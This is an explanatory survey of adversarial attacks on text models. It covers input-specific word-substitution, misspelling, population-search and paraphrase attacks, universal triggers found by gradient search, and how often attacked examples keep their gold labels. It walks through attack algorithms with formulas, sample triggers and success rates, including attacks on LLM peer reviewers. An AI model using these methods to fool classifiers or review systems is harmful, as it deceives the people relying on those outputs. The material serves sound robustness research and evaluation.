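# Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Models, and the Cost of Checking Their Labels

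## What an adversarial text example is, and how its label can become wrong

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer should stay the same. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early attacks on the linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004 and traces the name "adversarial example" to later work on image recognition. Some people build such examples to get past a deployed model. Others use them as test items or extra training data, because a model that scores well on ordinary text can still fail when a few words change.

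With text, most problems come from the requirement that the correct answer stay the same. When an attacker changes words, the meaning can change, and sometimes the correct answer changes too. If the model then switches to the new correct answer, the test wrongly counts this as an error.

### Two tasks and their gold labels

In sentiment classification, a model decides whether a text, often a film or restaurant review, is positive, like "Great character interaction", or negative. In natural language inference, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis, each a sentence, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (labelled "neutral"). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their writers the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This entails that there are animals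 outdoors, contradicts the claim that the pets are sitting on a couch, and leaves open whether some puppies are running to catch a stick.

The gold label is the answer scored as correct, and human annotators usually decide it. Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for each of about 57,000 of their sentence pairs, one from the person who wrote the pair and four from other annotators. Any label with at least three votes became the gold label. All five votes agreed on 58% of the pairs, and about 2% had no gold label. An individual annotator's label matched the gold label 89% of the time. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) describes the same five-vote procedure for a second corpus with more varied text.

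A gold label is a majority vote, and some votes were close even on the original, unaltered text. In one pair from the corpus of Bowman and colleagues, the premise describes a smiling woman in costume holding an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume. Three annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. Other labels depend on a convention about whether both sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if they do, but the pair is neutral if they may describe different events. Anyone who relabels an altered pair needs to know which convention the original annotators followed.

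### What counts as a success

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) describe an attack as a search for an altered input x_adv that meets a goal and passes every constraint. The search starts from an input x that the model F classifies correctly. The goal, G(F, x_adv), is for the model to give any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular label the attacker chose (a targeted attack). Each constraint, C₁ to Cₙ, is a yes-or-no test on the pair x and x_adv. A typical constraint is a minimum score for similarity of meaning, which a second model computes.

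No step in that recipe checks the gold label. The attack program copies the old label to the new text and counts an error when the model's output differs from it. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), warns that an example loses its purpose if the "should-be" output changes along with the model's output. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) argue that deciding whether the original label still applies is inherently a human task, so they leave it out of their automatic metrics.

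A valid example is an adversarial example for which the original gold label is still correct. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that no longer match the original label after the attack, whether or not that label is still correct. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 reviews right, and an attack finds a successful alteration for 720 of those 900. The attack success rate is 80%, and the classifier's accuracy after the attack is 18%. People then read all 720 altered reviews and find that the original label is still correct for 432. These 432 are confirmed failures, meaning model errors on examples whose labels somebody has checked and found valid, and they make up 48% of the 900. The other 288 are not evidence against the classifier, because its new answer is correct if the sentiment has flipped, and there may be no correct answer if the text has become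 nonsense.

The attacker's search method depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can compute the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the numbers that represent the input affects the loss, a score that grows as the model moves away from the gold label. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may include a confidence score for each label or only the winning label. NIST uses the terms more broadly, with "white-box" covering full knowledge of the system and its training data, and "gray-box" covering the cases in between. An attacker who cannot look inside the target can also build the attack on a substitute model and then try it on the target. Transfer is the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was built on.

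### Why one word can do what one pixel cannot

In the standard example from image recognition, a researcher adds faint noise to a picture of a panda and the classifier labels it a gibbon, though the picture still clearly shows a panda. The attacker can keep the change to each pixel below a fixed limit. A common limit, according to Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, is 10/255, about 4% of the brightness range. Changes of that size are nearly invisible, so the correct label normally stays the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) deals with exceptions, where a change within the limit does alter the correct label.

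An attacker cannot change a word by 4%, only replace it or leave it alone, and a reader can see every replacement. The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Xu and colleagues point out that adding "not" can reverse the sentiment of a sentence. They also point out that attacking text would be trivial without a requirement to keep the label, because an attacker could replace "amazing" with "awful" and the sentiment classifier would correctly change its answer.

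Published attacks produce such examples despite their constraints. Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for supposed synonyms, against a film-review classifier built on the language model BERT. One review said that "Jagger, Stoppard and director Michael Apted deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride." The attack changed three words, so that they delivered "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike." The classifier's prediction went from positive to negative, and the attack counted as a success. "Motorbike" is merely absurd, but "baffling" and "sappy" turn praise into complaint, so the old label is hard to defend. Morris and colleagues list the example as a violation of the constraint on meaning.

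A stricter version of the same attack produced a much better example. The original text said to skip the film and buy the Philip Glass soundtrack instead, and the classifier correctly labeled it negative. Changing "film" to "films" switched the prediction to positive. No reader would change the label because of a plural, so this is a real classifier error.

In the first case, the check on meaning failed. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues more generally that when a similarity model wrongly accepts a changed text, the flaw lies in the similarity model, regardless of what the classifier under attack does with the text. The error still counts against the classifier in the attack's success rate. The search is also likely to drift towards such cases, because an attack keeps the alterations that change the prediction, and with a reasonably good sentiment classifier, changing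 the sentiment is one of the surest ways to do that.

Some researchers make label-changing edits on purpose. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit test items slightly, usually in ways that changed the gold label, and then relabel them. In one item, replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of two events. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of their items. The "baffling" review is in effect a contrast item with its old label, so a classifier that reads it correctly would pass their test, but an adversarial test would count its answer as an error.

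An edit that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into modern and early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. An edit can also change the meaning without changing the label, as when a glowing review is given a different director's name but remains just as positive. A checker therefore has to ask whether the label is still correct, not just whether the meaning is the same.

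### One alteration per input, or one for all

TextFooler starts again with every review, which makes it an input-specific attack: it searches for a separate alteration for each input. A universal attack looks for a single alteration, a universal perturbation, that works on many inputs at once. The idea comes from images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed one faint pattern per network, and for two of their six networks it changed the prediction on more than 90% of images that had played no part in computing it. The pattern for a third network, VGG-19, also changed more than half of the predictions of each of the other five. (Their "fooling ratio" counts every changed prediction, whether or not the first one was right, so it is not an attack success rate in the sense above.)

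In text, the universal perturbation is often a trigger, a short sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the attacker adds to any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, optimised triggers with white-box access to one model and found that they transferred to other models on every task considered. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) gives "zoning tapping fiennes" as an example of such a trigger. Triggers are practical because the attacker can compute them in advance. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, argue that in many real settings an attacker cannot compute a new perturbation for each input as it arrives.

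The formal difference is one of order. Write d for an alteration from some permitted set, L(x, d) for the loss on input x after alteration d, measured against x's gold label, and E for the average over inputs. An input-specific attack picks the worst alteration for each input and then averages:

E[ max over d of L(x, d) ]

A universal attack averages first and then picks the one alteration with the highest average:

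max over d of E[ L(x, d) ]

Over the same set of alterations, the universal value can never exceed the input-specific value. On each input, the loss from any single alteration is at most the highest loss that any alteration in the set causes on that input, so its average loss over all inputs is at most the input-specific value. This holds for every alteration, including the universal one with the highest average loss. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, prove it in much the same way, noting that an input-specific attacker could always use the universal perturbation on every input. They also show that the universal value cannot fall below the ordinary loss on unaltered inputs if leaving the input alone is among the options.

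A toy example shows how large the gap can be. It has four inputs that the model gets right, three possible alterations, and a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the attack success rate.

| | Alteration A | Alteration B | Alteration C | Best choice for this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | error | correct | correct | A |
| Input 2 | error | correct | correct | A |
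| Input 3 | correct | error | correct | B |
| Input 4 | correct | correct | error | C |
| Success rate | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |

The universal attacker does best with A, which succeeds on 50% of the inputs. The input-specific attacker uses A twice, B once and C once, and succeeds on 100%. Mummadi and colleagues describe the inputs as competing to determine the shared perturbation. In this example, A fails on inputs 3 and 4. They also consider perturbations shared by only a small group of inputs, which fall between the universal and input-specific cases. If the attacker may choose one alteration per pair of inputs, the success rate is 100% for the pair 1 and 2 and 50% for each of the other five possible pairs, an average of about 58%.

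The inequality is of limited use for comparing published results. It compares exact maxima, but real attacks only search for them, so a weak input-specific search can score below a good universal one. It also requires both attackers to choose from the same alterations, which they rarely do in text. A synonym attack can replace "riveting" only in a review that contains the word, while a trigger attack adds tokens that no synonym attack would use. A trigger could therefore have a higher success rate than TextFooler without contradicting the inequality.

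The loss L also compares the model's answer with the original gold label, whether or not that label still holds. Suppose that in the toy case alteration A reverses the meaning of input 2, so that the model's new answer is correct. If that example no longer counts as a failure, the input-specific attack has three confirmed failures out of four, or 75%. The best universal attack has one, so its rate drops from 50% to 25%.

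## Building an attack for one input at a time

An attacker can try every possible alteration on every input when there are only three, as in the toy example. Word replacement allows far too many for that. A text with W words and T possible substitutes for each word has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). Eight words with 50 substitutes each give about 46 trillion versions. An input-specific attack therefore tries a tiny share of them and uses the model's outputs to decide what to try next.

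### TextFooler on one short review

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that produced the "baffling" film review. One of the paper's own examples is shorter: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The target model, an LSTM (a small recurrent network) trained on film reviews, correctly classified this text as negative. TextFooler has black-box access and needs the model's confidence scores as well as its label. The paper prints only the text before and after the attack, so the scores in this walk-through are illustrative.

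Suppose the classifier starts out 95% confident in "negative". The attack deletes each of the twelve words in turn and queries the model again. A word's importance is the fall in confidence when it is missing:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

Here X is the text, Y is its label and F_Y is the model's score for that label. If deleting "contrived" lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.70, its importance is 0.25. If deleting "cast" lowers it to 0.94, its importance is 0.01. When a deletion alone changes the predicted label, the formula also adds the rise in the new label's score. The attack then sorts the words by importance and excludes function words such as "the" and "from" from the list, because replacing them would damage the grammar.

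The attack starts with the most important word and searches for substitutes in a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that related words lie close together. TextFooler uses an embedding that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together, and takes up to 50 neighbours whose similarity to the original word is above 0.7. Suppose that "engineered" is among the neighbours of "contrived".

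The substitutes then go through two filters. The first keeps only substitutes with the same part of speech as the original word, so an adjective can only be replaced by another adjective. The second puts each remaining substitute into the sentence and compares the new sentence with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. If the similarity is too low, the filter discards the substitute.

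The attack sends every surviving version to the classifier. If any of them change the prediction, the attack picks the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word. For this review, the search might go as follows.

| Replacement | Confidence in "negative" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | Negative |
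| contrived → engineered | 0.81 | Negative |
| situations → circumstances | 0.63 | Negative |
| totally → fully | 0.44 | Positive |

The published example makes these three replacements. "Engineered" is a little milder than "contrived", but a review with characters described as "estranged from reality" is still negative. The original label is still correct, so the classifier made a real error.

The method is less safe when a word has several senses, because the embedding gives each word the same neighbours in every context. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other". They also describe an error that matters more for labels. The premise "a kid with red hat is running" entails the hypothesis "a kid is running", but if "kid" becomes "girl" in the hypothesis, the correct label changes to neutral, since the kid may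 be a boy. TextFooler's typical label error is a near-synonym like this one, which is too specific for the task but would do no harm in a film review.

The sentence filter is weakest where this error is most likely. Jin and colleagues note that the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts as short as those used for natural language inference, mostly under 20 tokens. It is also unclear which text the filter compares each candidate with. They write that it is the original, but their printed algorithm uses the text as it stands after earlier replacements. Under the second version, several small shifts can each pass the filter yet add up to a large change from the original.

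In 2019 the attack cut the accuracy of a BERT film-review classifier from 86.0% to 11.5%. That is a success rate of 87%, not adjusted for cases where the replacements changed a review's correct label. Much of the drop depended on the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in random order, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

### Substitutes that fit the context

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaced the synonym list with a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words. The model is an ordinary copy of BERT, used against a classifier built on BERT. The attack ranks words much as TextFooler does, but masks each word instead of deleting it. It then feeds the text to the language model and takes the most probable words at each position as substitutes.

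In this second step, the attack leaves every word visible. Li and colleagues explain why with the sentence "I like the cat." If "cat" is hidden, "dog" fits just as well, but when "cat" is visible, the model's suggestions tend to stay closer to the original word. One pass also yields substitutes for every position, and because the model processes the whole sentence, they usually fit the grammar.

But a word that fits the context may not mean the same thing as the word it replaces. "Good" and "bad" fit most of the same sentences, and Li and colleagues say that BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms. They use a dictionary to remove antonyms for sentiment tasks, but they don't describe a similar filter for natural language inference, where an antonym can also turn entailment into contradiction.

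A substitution can make the gold label doubtful even when the new word isn't the opposite of the old one. In one of the successes Li and colleagues published, the premise is "Some rooms have balconies" and the hypothesis is that all of the rooms have them. The gold label is contradiction, which makes sense if "some" implies "not all". The attack changed "Some" to "Many", and the classifier switched to neutral. That answer is defensible, because if many rooms have balconies, perhaps all of them do. On a strictly logical reading, the original pair was neutral too. Li and colleagues present the example as one that would not mislead a human judge, but a checker could reasonably reject it.

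The antonym problem also appears in *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which uses TextFooler and BERT-Attack on scientific papers to mislead language models that write peer reviews. Comparing its two altered versions of a sentence about a model for discovering relations suggests that TextFooler changed "model" to "paragon", which is odd but harmless, while BERT-Attack changed "implicit" to "explicit", which reverses the technical claim. If the language model then gives the paper a different score, the new score may be justified.

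### Misspellings

TextBugger, by Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), mostly damages words instead of replacing them. For each important word it generates five "bugs" and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most:

- a space inserted into a short word ("f oolish")
- a letter deleted from the middle ("folish")
- two neighbouring inner letters swapped ("fooilsh")
- a letter replaced by a lookalike or a neighbour on the keyboard ("fo0lish")
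- the whole word replaced by a near neighbour in an embedding ("silly")

The first four exploit the fixed vocabulary of classifiers from that period. These classifiers treated any word outside the vocabulary as "unknown", so one wrong letter could stop the model from recognising "foolish" while a human still could. BERT instead splits a rare word into smaller pieces, so a typo no longer removes the word completely from the model's input.

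Typos preserve the correct label more often than synonyms do, if the reader can still work out the intended word. When a typo does change the correct label, it has usually produced a different real word. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, give the example of changing "she" to "he" in a text for a classifier that identifies gender. TextBugger's rules happen to exclude that change because they keep the first and last letters fixed, but they would still allow "friend" to become "fiend" or "united" to become "untied".

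The fifth bug has the same weakness as any embedding, which is that neighbouring words can differ in meaning. Li, Ji and colleagues noticed that in one popular embedding "better" was the nearest neighbour of "worst". They switched to another embedding, GloVe, and took only the five nearest words, but their claim that this guaranteed similar meanings is doubtful. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues also started from GloVe in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), but they first adjusted it so that near neighbours would be synonyms.

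TextBugger has a white-box version that ranks words by gradients. Its black-box version saves queries on long texts by scoring each sentence separately, then working through the sentences that most support the model's answer. In 2018, it changed the output of Amazon's commercial sentiment service on every IMDB film review the service had originally classified correctly, taking an average of 4.6 seconds per review. It succeeded on 70% against Google's service, taking an average of 33 seconds per review.

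### Populations of candidate texts

TextFooler never undoes a word replacement, so the search fails if the best first change can't be extended into a successful attack. Population-based attacks keep many altered versions of the same input and combine them.

Alzantot and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one word replaced. To make a replacement, it chooses a word at random, finds up to eight near neighbours, keeps the four that a language model rates as fitting the context best, and uses the one that most raises the wrong label's score. If no copy changes the prediction, the algorithm creates a new generation. It draws pairs of parents, favouring those with a higher score for the wrong label, builds each child by taking each word at random from one parent or the other, and then makes one more replacement in the child. It also keeps the best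 text of the old generation unchanged, and it runs for up to 20 generations.

Against an LSTM trained on IMDB reviews, the genetic attack succeeded on 97% of texts. Making the same kind of replacement one after another, without a population, succeeded on 52%. In a natural language inference example, the premise describes a runner who strives for the finish line. The genetic attack changed "runner" to "racer" in the hypothesis, and the classifier switched from entailment to contradiction. Most people would probably accept that the runner is a racer, but someone who does not would change the label to neutral, which would make the example invalid even though "contradiction" would still be wrong.

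Zang and colleagues search for word substitutions with particle swarm optimisation. Each particle is an altered version of the text that changes from round to round. In each round, it may take words from its own best version so far and from the swarm's best version, and a word may also be replaced at random. The substitutes come from HowNet, a dictionary that describes each word sense by basic units of meaning called sememes. Two words can replace each other if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other.

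This gives the search many more substitutes, about 14 per word on IMDB compared with 3.4 for the method of Alzantot and colleagues. For "pie" in a sentence about a broken pie dish, HowNet offered cheese, popcorn, ham, pizza and dozens of other words that share a category with "pie" but not a meaning. Swapping one food for another rarely changes the sentiment of a film review, but it can make the label wrong in an inference task, because a hypothesis about popcorn does not follow from a premise about pie. This attack's label errors therefore typically come from replacing a word with another in the same category, such as one food or animal with another.

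Zang and colleagues report success against a BERT classifier on 78.9% of hypotheses from the corpus of Bowman and colleagues. They asked people to check labels only on a sentiment dataset, so nobody knows how many of those hypotheses kept their original labels.

### New sentence structures

Paraphrase attacks rewrite the whole sentence. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a network called SCPN on sentence pairs from a corpus of more than 50 million paraphrases, made by translating Czech sentences into English and pairing the translations with the original English versions. SCPN takes a sentence and a template, which is the top two levels of a grammatical tree, and tries to rewrite the sentence in that form. With one template, it turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in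 watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure." The classifier got the first version right and the second wrong, though the correct label is clearly the same for both.

To attack an input, Iyyer and colleagues generate ten paraphrases from ten templates and count the attack as a success if the classifier mislabels any of them. In 2018 this attack succeeded on 41.8% of film-review sentences against an LSTM. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) runs the same attack but picks one of the ten paraphrases by scoring how much each confuses the model and whether it and the original imply each other.

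Some sentences do not fit their template. For example, SCPN turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "look at the time the thief comes", which loses the compliment. Iyyer and colleagues warn that a paraphrase can drop an informative clause or a negation, and this is the method's typical label error. SCPN writes the ten paraphrases without using the model under attack, so the search cannot move towards a label-changing edit one word at a time. But choosing the paraphrase that fools the model still favours any that lost the clause that determines the label.

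### What each search costs

The usual measure of cost is the number of queries to the target model per input. Li, Ma and colleagues compared three attacks on classifiers built on BERT in 2020. (For the two longest kinds of text, the genetic attack ran on only 50 samples.)

| Text | Average words | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference hypotheses (SNLI) | 8 | 16 | 60 | 613 |
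| News items (AG News) | 43 | 213 | 357 | 3,495 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 454 | 1,134 | 6,493 |
| News articles (Fake News) | 885 | 1,558 | 4,403 | 28,508 |

On IMDB, BERT-Attack took 16 seconds per review, TextFooler took 42 seconds and the genetic attack took 43 minutes. At those speeds, attacking 1,000 reviews would take about four and a half hours with BERT-Attack, twelve hours with TextFooler and thirty days with the genetic attack. SCPN needs only ten queries per input, regardless of length, but generating the paraphrases also takes time.

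None of this work carries over to the next input, so a second batch of 1,000 reviews takes as much work as the first. Each successful attack also produces a new text with its own changes, so a person who wants to confirm the model's failures has to read every one.

These attacks differ in both their search method and their source of substitutes, so it is hard to tell how much the extra queries help. Yoo and colleagues used *TextAttack* (2020), a software library that describes each attack as a set of interchangeable parts, to change only the search method while keeping the substitutes and filters fixed. The results below are for a BERT film-review classifier.

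| Search method | Success, embedding substitutes | Queries | Success, HowNet substitutes | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 17.0% | 29 | 53.6% | 59 |
| Genetic algorithm | 21.8% | 516 | 80.0% | 1,670 |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% | 2,413 | 82.4% | 2,039 |

With embedding substitutes, the particle swarm used 83 times as many queries as the ranking method and raised the success rate by about five percentage points. Switching the ranking method from embedding substitutes to HowNet raised it by almost 37 points and only doubled the queries. The source of substitutes therefore mattered more than the search method, but a source that offers more substitutes is also more likely to include words that change the text's correct label. Yoo and colleagues point out more generally that a larger search space means a looser definition of a valid example. When a paper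 reports a higher success rate for a new attack, the first thing to compare is which substitutes the attack allows.

The attacker's access to the model also limits which attacks will work. TextFooler, BERT-Attack, TextBugger's black-box version and both population-based attacks need confidence scores. If a service returns only the winning label, deleting a word usually doesn't change the output, so an attack can't rank words by their effect. SCPN, as Iyyer and colleagues run it, needs only the label. Researchers are still working on word-level attacks that need only the label, and *LBA* (2026) proposes one for attackers who can make only a few queries.

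### Results on newer language models

The success rates above come from tests on BERT, smaller networks and commercial services between 2018 and 2020, so they aren't reliable estimates for a current language model. Some recent papers still use such targets. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) runs TextFooler and BERT-Attack on three models with 110 to 250 million parameters, including BERT.

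Other papers attack general-purpose language models, though not the newest ones. *SEP-Attack* (2026) tests whether its attacks transfer to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. Before any attack, these models classified only 75% to 82% of AG News items correctly, while the BERT classifier that Li, Ma and colleagues attacked in 2020 got 94% right. Low accuracy after an attack can therefore partly reflect low accuracy before it. The attack success rate avoids this problem because it counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack.

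*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses one language model to rewrite the input and another to check that the result is still similar to the original. The adaptive version of the attack revises the text over several rounds, though it already had notable success against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B before the first revision. Like SCPN, this is a paraphrase attack, but it produces much better text, so garbled sentences should be rarer. A fluent rewrite can still soften a complaint or leave out a qualification, and the attack relies on the second model's similarity check to catch such changes.

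Because a new search for every model takes many queries, many researchers reuse existing adversarial examples. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) tests language models on AdvGLUE++, a collection of texts altered by TextBugger, TextFooler and the particle swarm attack. This needs only one query per text, but it measures only how well attacks transfer from other models. The paper reports the drop in accuracy from the original texts to the altered ones, which differs from the attack success rate. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the drop is 30 points, but the attack success rate is at least 33% (30/90). It is higher if the model also gets right some altered texts whose originals it got wrong.

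*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) measures the confidence that language models state, rather than their accuracy, on sentiment texts and their versions in AdvGLUE, an earlier collection of examples that people had screened. Attacks aimed directly at confidence lowered it more than the AdvGLUE texts did, by an average of 20% when they worked. Because such attacks are expensive, the researchers ran only some of them on GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B.

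*DecisionRobust* (2026) has the most informative recent numbers because it reports success both before and after a label check. It tests six systems, which it calls decision models. The researchers took 10,093 altered texts from attacks on one of them, Jev, and sent the same texts to the other five. In the table, "Raw" means at least one altered version of a text succeeded, and "Checked" means at least one successful version also passed the label check. The figures are for one of the paper's test formats, on film-review sentences from SST-2 and exam questions from MMLU.

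| Model | SST-2 raw | SST-2 checked | MMLU raw | MMLU checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (source of the attacks) | 93.9% | 73.5% | 99.0% | 64.1% |
| KEV | 70.2% | 34.0% | 95.6% | 50.0% |
| AutoTrust | 75.5% | 24.5% | 92.6% | 25.5% |
| OpenJEV | 64.6% | 16.7% | 91.2% | 23.5% |
| Bosun | 68.1% | 31.9% | 71.9% | 62.5% |
| Liquid D1 | 77.6% | 38.8% | 96.9% | 42.7% |

The samples are only 50 texts for SST-2 and 114 for MMLU, so one SST-2 text accounts for about two percentage points. Even so, Jev has a checked success rate of 73.5% on SST-2, so input-specific attacks still find many real errors in at least one recent system.

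The label check removes half or more of the apparent SST-2 successes on the other five models, compared with about a fifth on Jev. A likely reason is that texts with changed labels transfer unusually well. If an alteration really turns a positive review into a negative one, every competent model will switch its answer, while a weakness in Jev may not exist in the other models. The effect varies by task. On a set of spam messages, the check lowered the five models' success rates from between 22% and 56% to between 10% and 44%.

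## Building one perturbation that works on many inputs

The standard way to find a trigger is the search that Wallace and colleagues published in 2019, and most later methods change one part of it. The search needs white-box access to a model and a set of inputs that share a gold label, such as positive reviews. It returns a few words that push the model towards one chosen wrong answer when an attacker adds them to the start of those inputs.

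### The search, one word at a time

The search tries to solve this problem:

find the t_adv that minimises E[ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

Here t is the text of one input, t_adv is the trigger, and the semicolon means that the trigger comes before the text. f is the model, and ỹ is the wrong label the attacker wants. L is the loss measured against ỹ, so it is low when the model gives ỹ a high probability. E is the average over all inputs. Because the attack is targeted, the search minimises the average loss against ỹ instead of maximising the loss against the gold label.

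Nobody can test every trigger, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion triggers of three words. The search starts with a placeholder, "the the the", and improves one position at a time. It uses the gradient to guess which words are worth testing:

estimated change in loss = (e′ − e) · g

In this formula, e is the embedding of the current word in that position, and e′ is the embedding of a possible replacement. The gradient g measures how the loss responds to small changes in e, averaged over a batch of inputs. The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The formula is a first-order estimate, so it assumes the loss changes at the same rate all the way from e to e′. Wallace and colleagues adapted it from HotFlip, an earlier attack on single inputs.

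Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates (real ones have hundreds) and the batch contains three positive reviews. The trigger's first word is "the", with embedding e = (0.2, 0.1). The gradients at that position are (1.0, −0.5) for the first review, (0.6, −0.7) for the second and (−0.1, −0.3) for the third, so the average is g = (0.5, −0.5). One candidate replacement is "lamp", with embedding (0.1, 0.9). Replacing "the" with "lamp" changes the embedding by (−0.1, 0.8), so the estimated change in loss is (−0.1 × 0.5) + (0.8 × −0.5) = −0.45. The table shows the same calculation for three candidates, both for each review and for the batch.

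| Candidate | Embedding | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Batch average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tapping | (−0.6, 0.5) | −1.00 | −0.76 | −0.04 | −0.60 |
| lamp | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.50 | −0.62 | −0.23 | −0.45 |
| river | (0.7, 0.3) | +0.40 | +0.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |

An attack on review 3 alone would choose "lamp". An attack that averages over the batch would choose "tapping", which has almost no effect on review 3 but a large effect on the other two.

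The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing one word with another is a large change. The search therefore takes the best few candidates and runs the model on the batch with each one. Suppose the average loss is now 2.00, and the actual loss is 1.70 with "tapping" and 1.45 with "lamp". The search then puts "lamp" in the first position, even though its estimate was worse.

The search then moves to the second position and the third. It can use beam search, which keeps several partial triggers instead of only the best one. After the last position, it returns to the first with a new batch. It stops when the trigger no longer changes.

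For sentiment, Wallace and colleagues tested 20 candidates per position and kept only one partial trigger, so one pass over a three-word trigger runs the model on about 60 versions of the batch. The estimates cover the whole vocabulary but take less computation than a single run of the model. Testing more candidates improved the results greatly, but keeping more partial triggers made little or no difference for classifiers. Searches from different random starting points ended with similar losses, so a model usually has many effective triggers.

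### Accuracy with and without the trigger

Wallace and colleagues searched on one set of texts and measured the accuracies reported below on a separate set. Their main sentiment classifier was an LSTM trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews. They excluded every word in a sentiment lexicon from the search, because it could otherwise return words like "amazing" for negative reviews.

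In 2019 the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" cut this classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, an attack success rate of at least 66%. A one-word trigger lowered accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%. On negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%.

For natural language inference, adding a single word in front of the hypothesis was enough for an attack. Wallace and colleagues ran the search using the averaged gradients of two models, ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model (DA). They left a third model, a version of DA with different embeddings (DA-ELMo), out of the search. The table shows accuracy with and without the word "nobody".

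| Model | Part of the search | Entailment, no trigger | Entailment, "nobody" | Neutral, no trigger | Neutral, "nobody" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | Yes | 89.49% | 0.03% | 84.62% | 0.53% |
| DA | Yes | 89.46% | 0.15% | 79.71% | 8.45% |
| DA-ELMo | No | 90.88% | 0.50% | 83.04% | 13.61% |

DA labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions after "nobody" was added. These accuracies use the original gold labels, which may no longer be correct with the added word. Contradiction pairs were much harder to attack. The most effective single words left accuracy on them between about 61% and 80%, depending on the word and the model.

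Triggers also work on some later classifiers. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, attacked DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Five tokens reduced its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and ten reduced it to 0.4%. But they don't print either trigger, so readers can't tell whether the tokens included sentiment words that would make the model's new answer reasonable.

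### Triggers that look more like English

Both a person and a simple program will notice that something is wrong with a review that starts with "zoning tapping fiennes". Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, point out that these three words occur an average of 14 times each in SST, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary inputs.

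Song and colleagues' own method, NUTS, uses a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase, and it searches over those numbers rather than over words. At each step it puts the phrase in front of a batch of inputs, computes how the classifier's loss depends on the numbers, and moves them a little in the direction that raises the loss. A limit keeps the numbers close to their starting values, because the generator produces poor English when they drift too far. They ran this from 256 starting points and ranked the resulting phrases by a score that combined the classifier's accuracy with how improbable the phrase was under the language model GPT-2.

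They compared NUTS with Wallace and colleagues' search method, using eight-word triggers for both. They tested the triggers on an LSTM for sentiment analysis and on ESIM for natural language inference.

| Inputs | No trigger | Wallace search | NUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.00% | 15.51% | 26.95% |
| Negative reviews | 82.57% | 2.85% | 8.55% |
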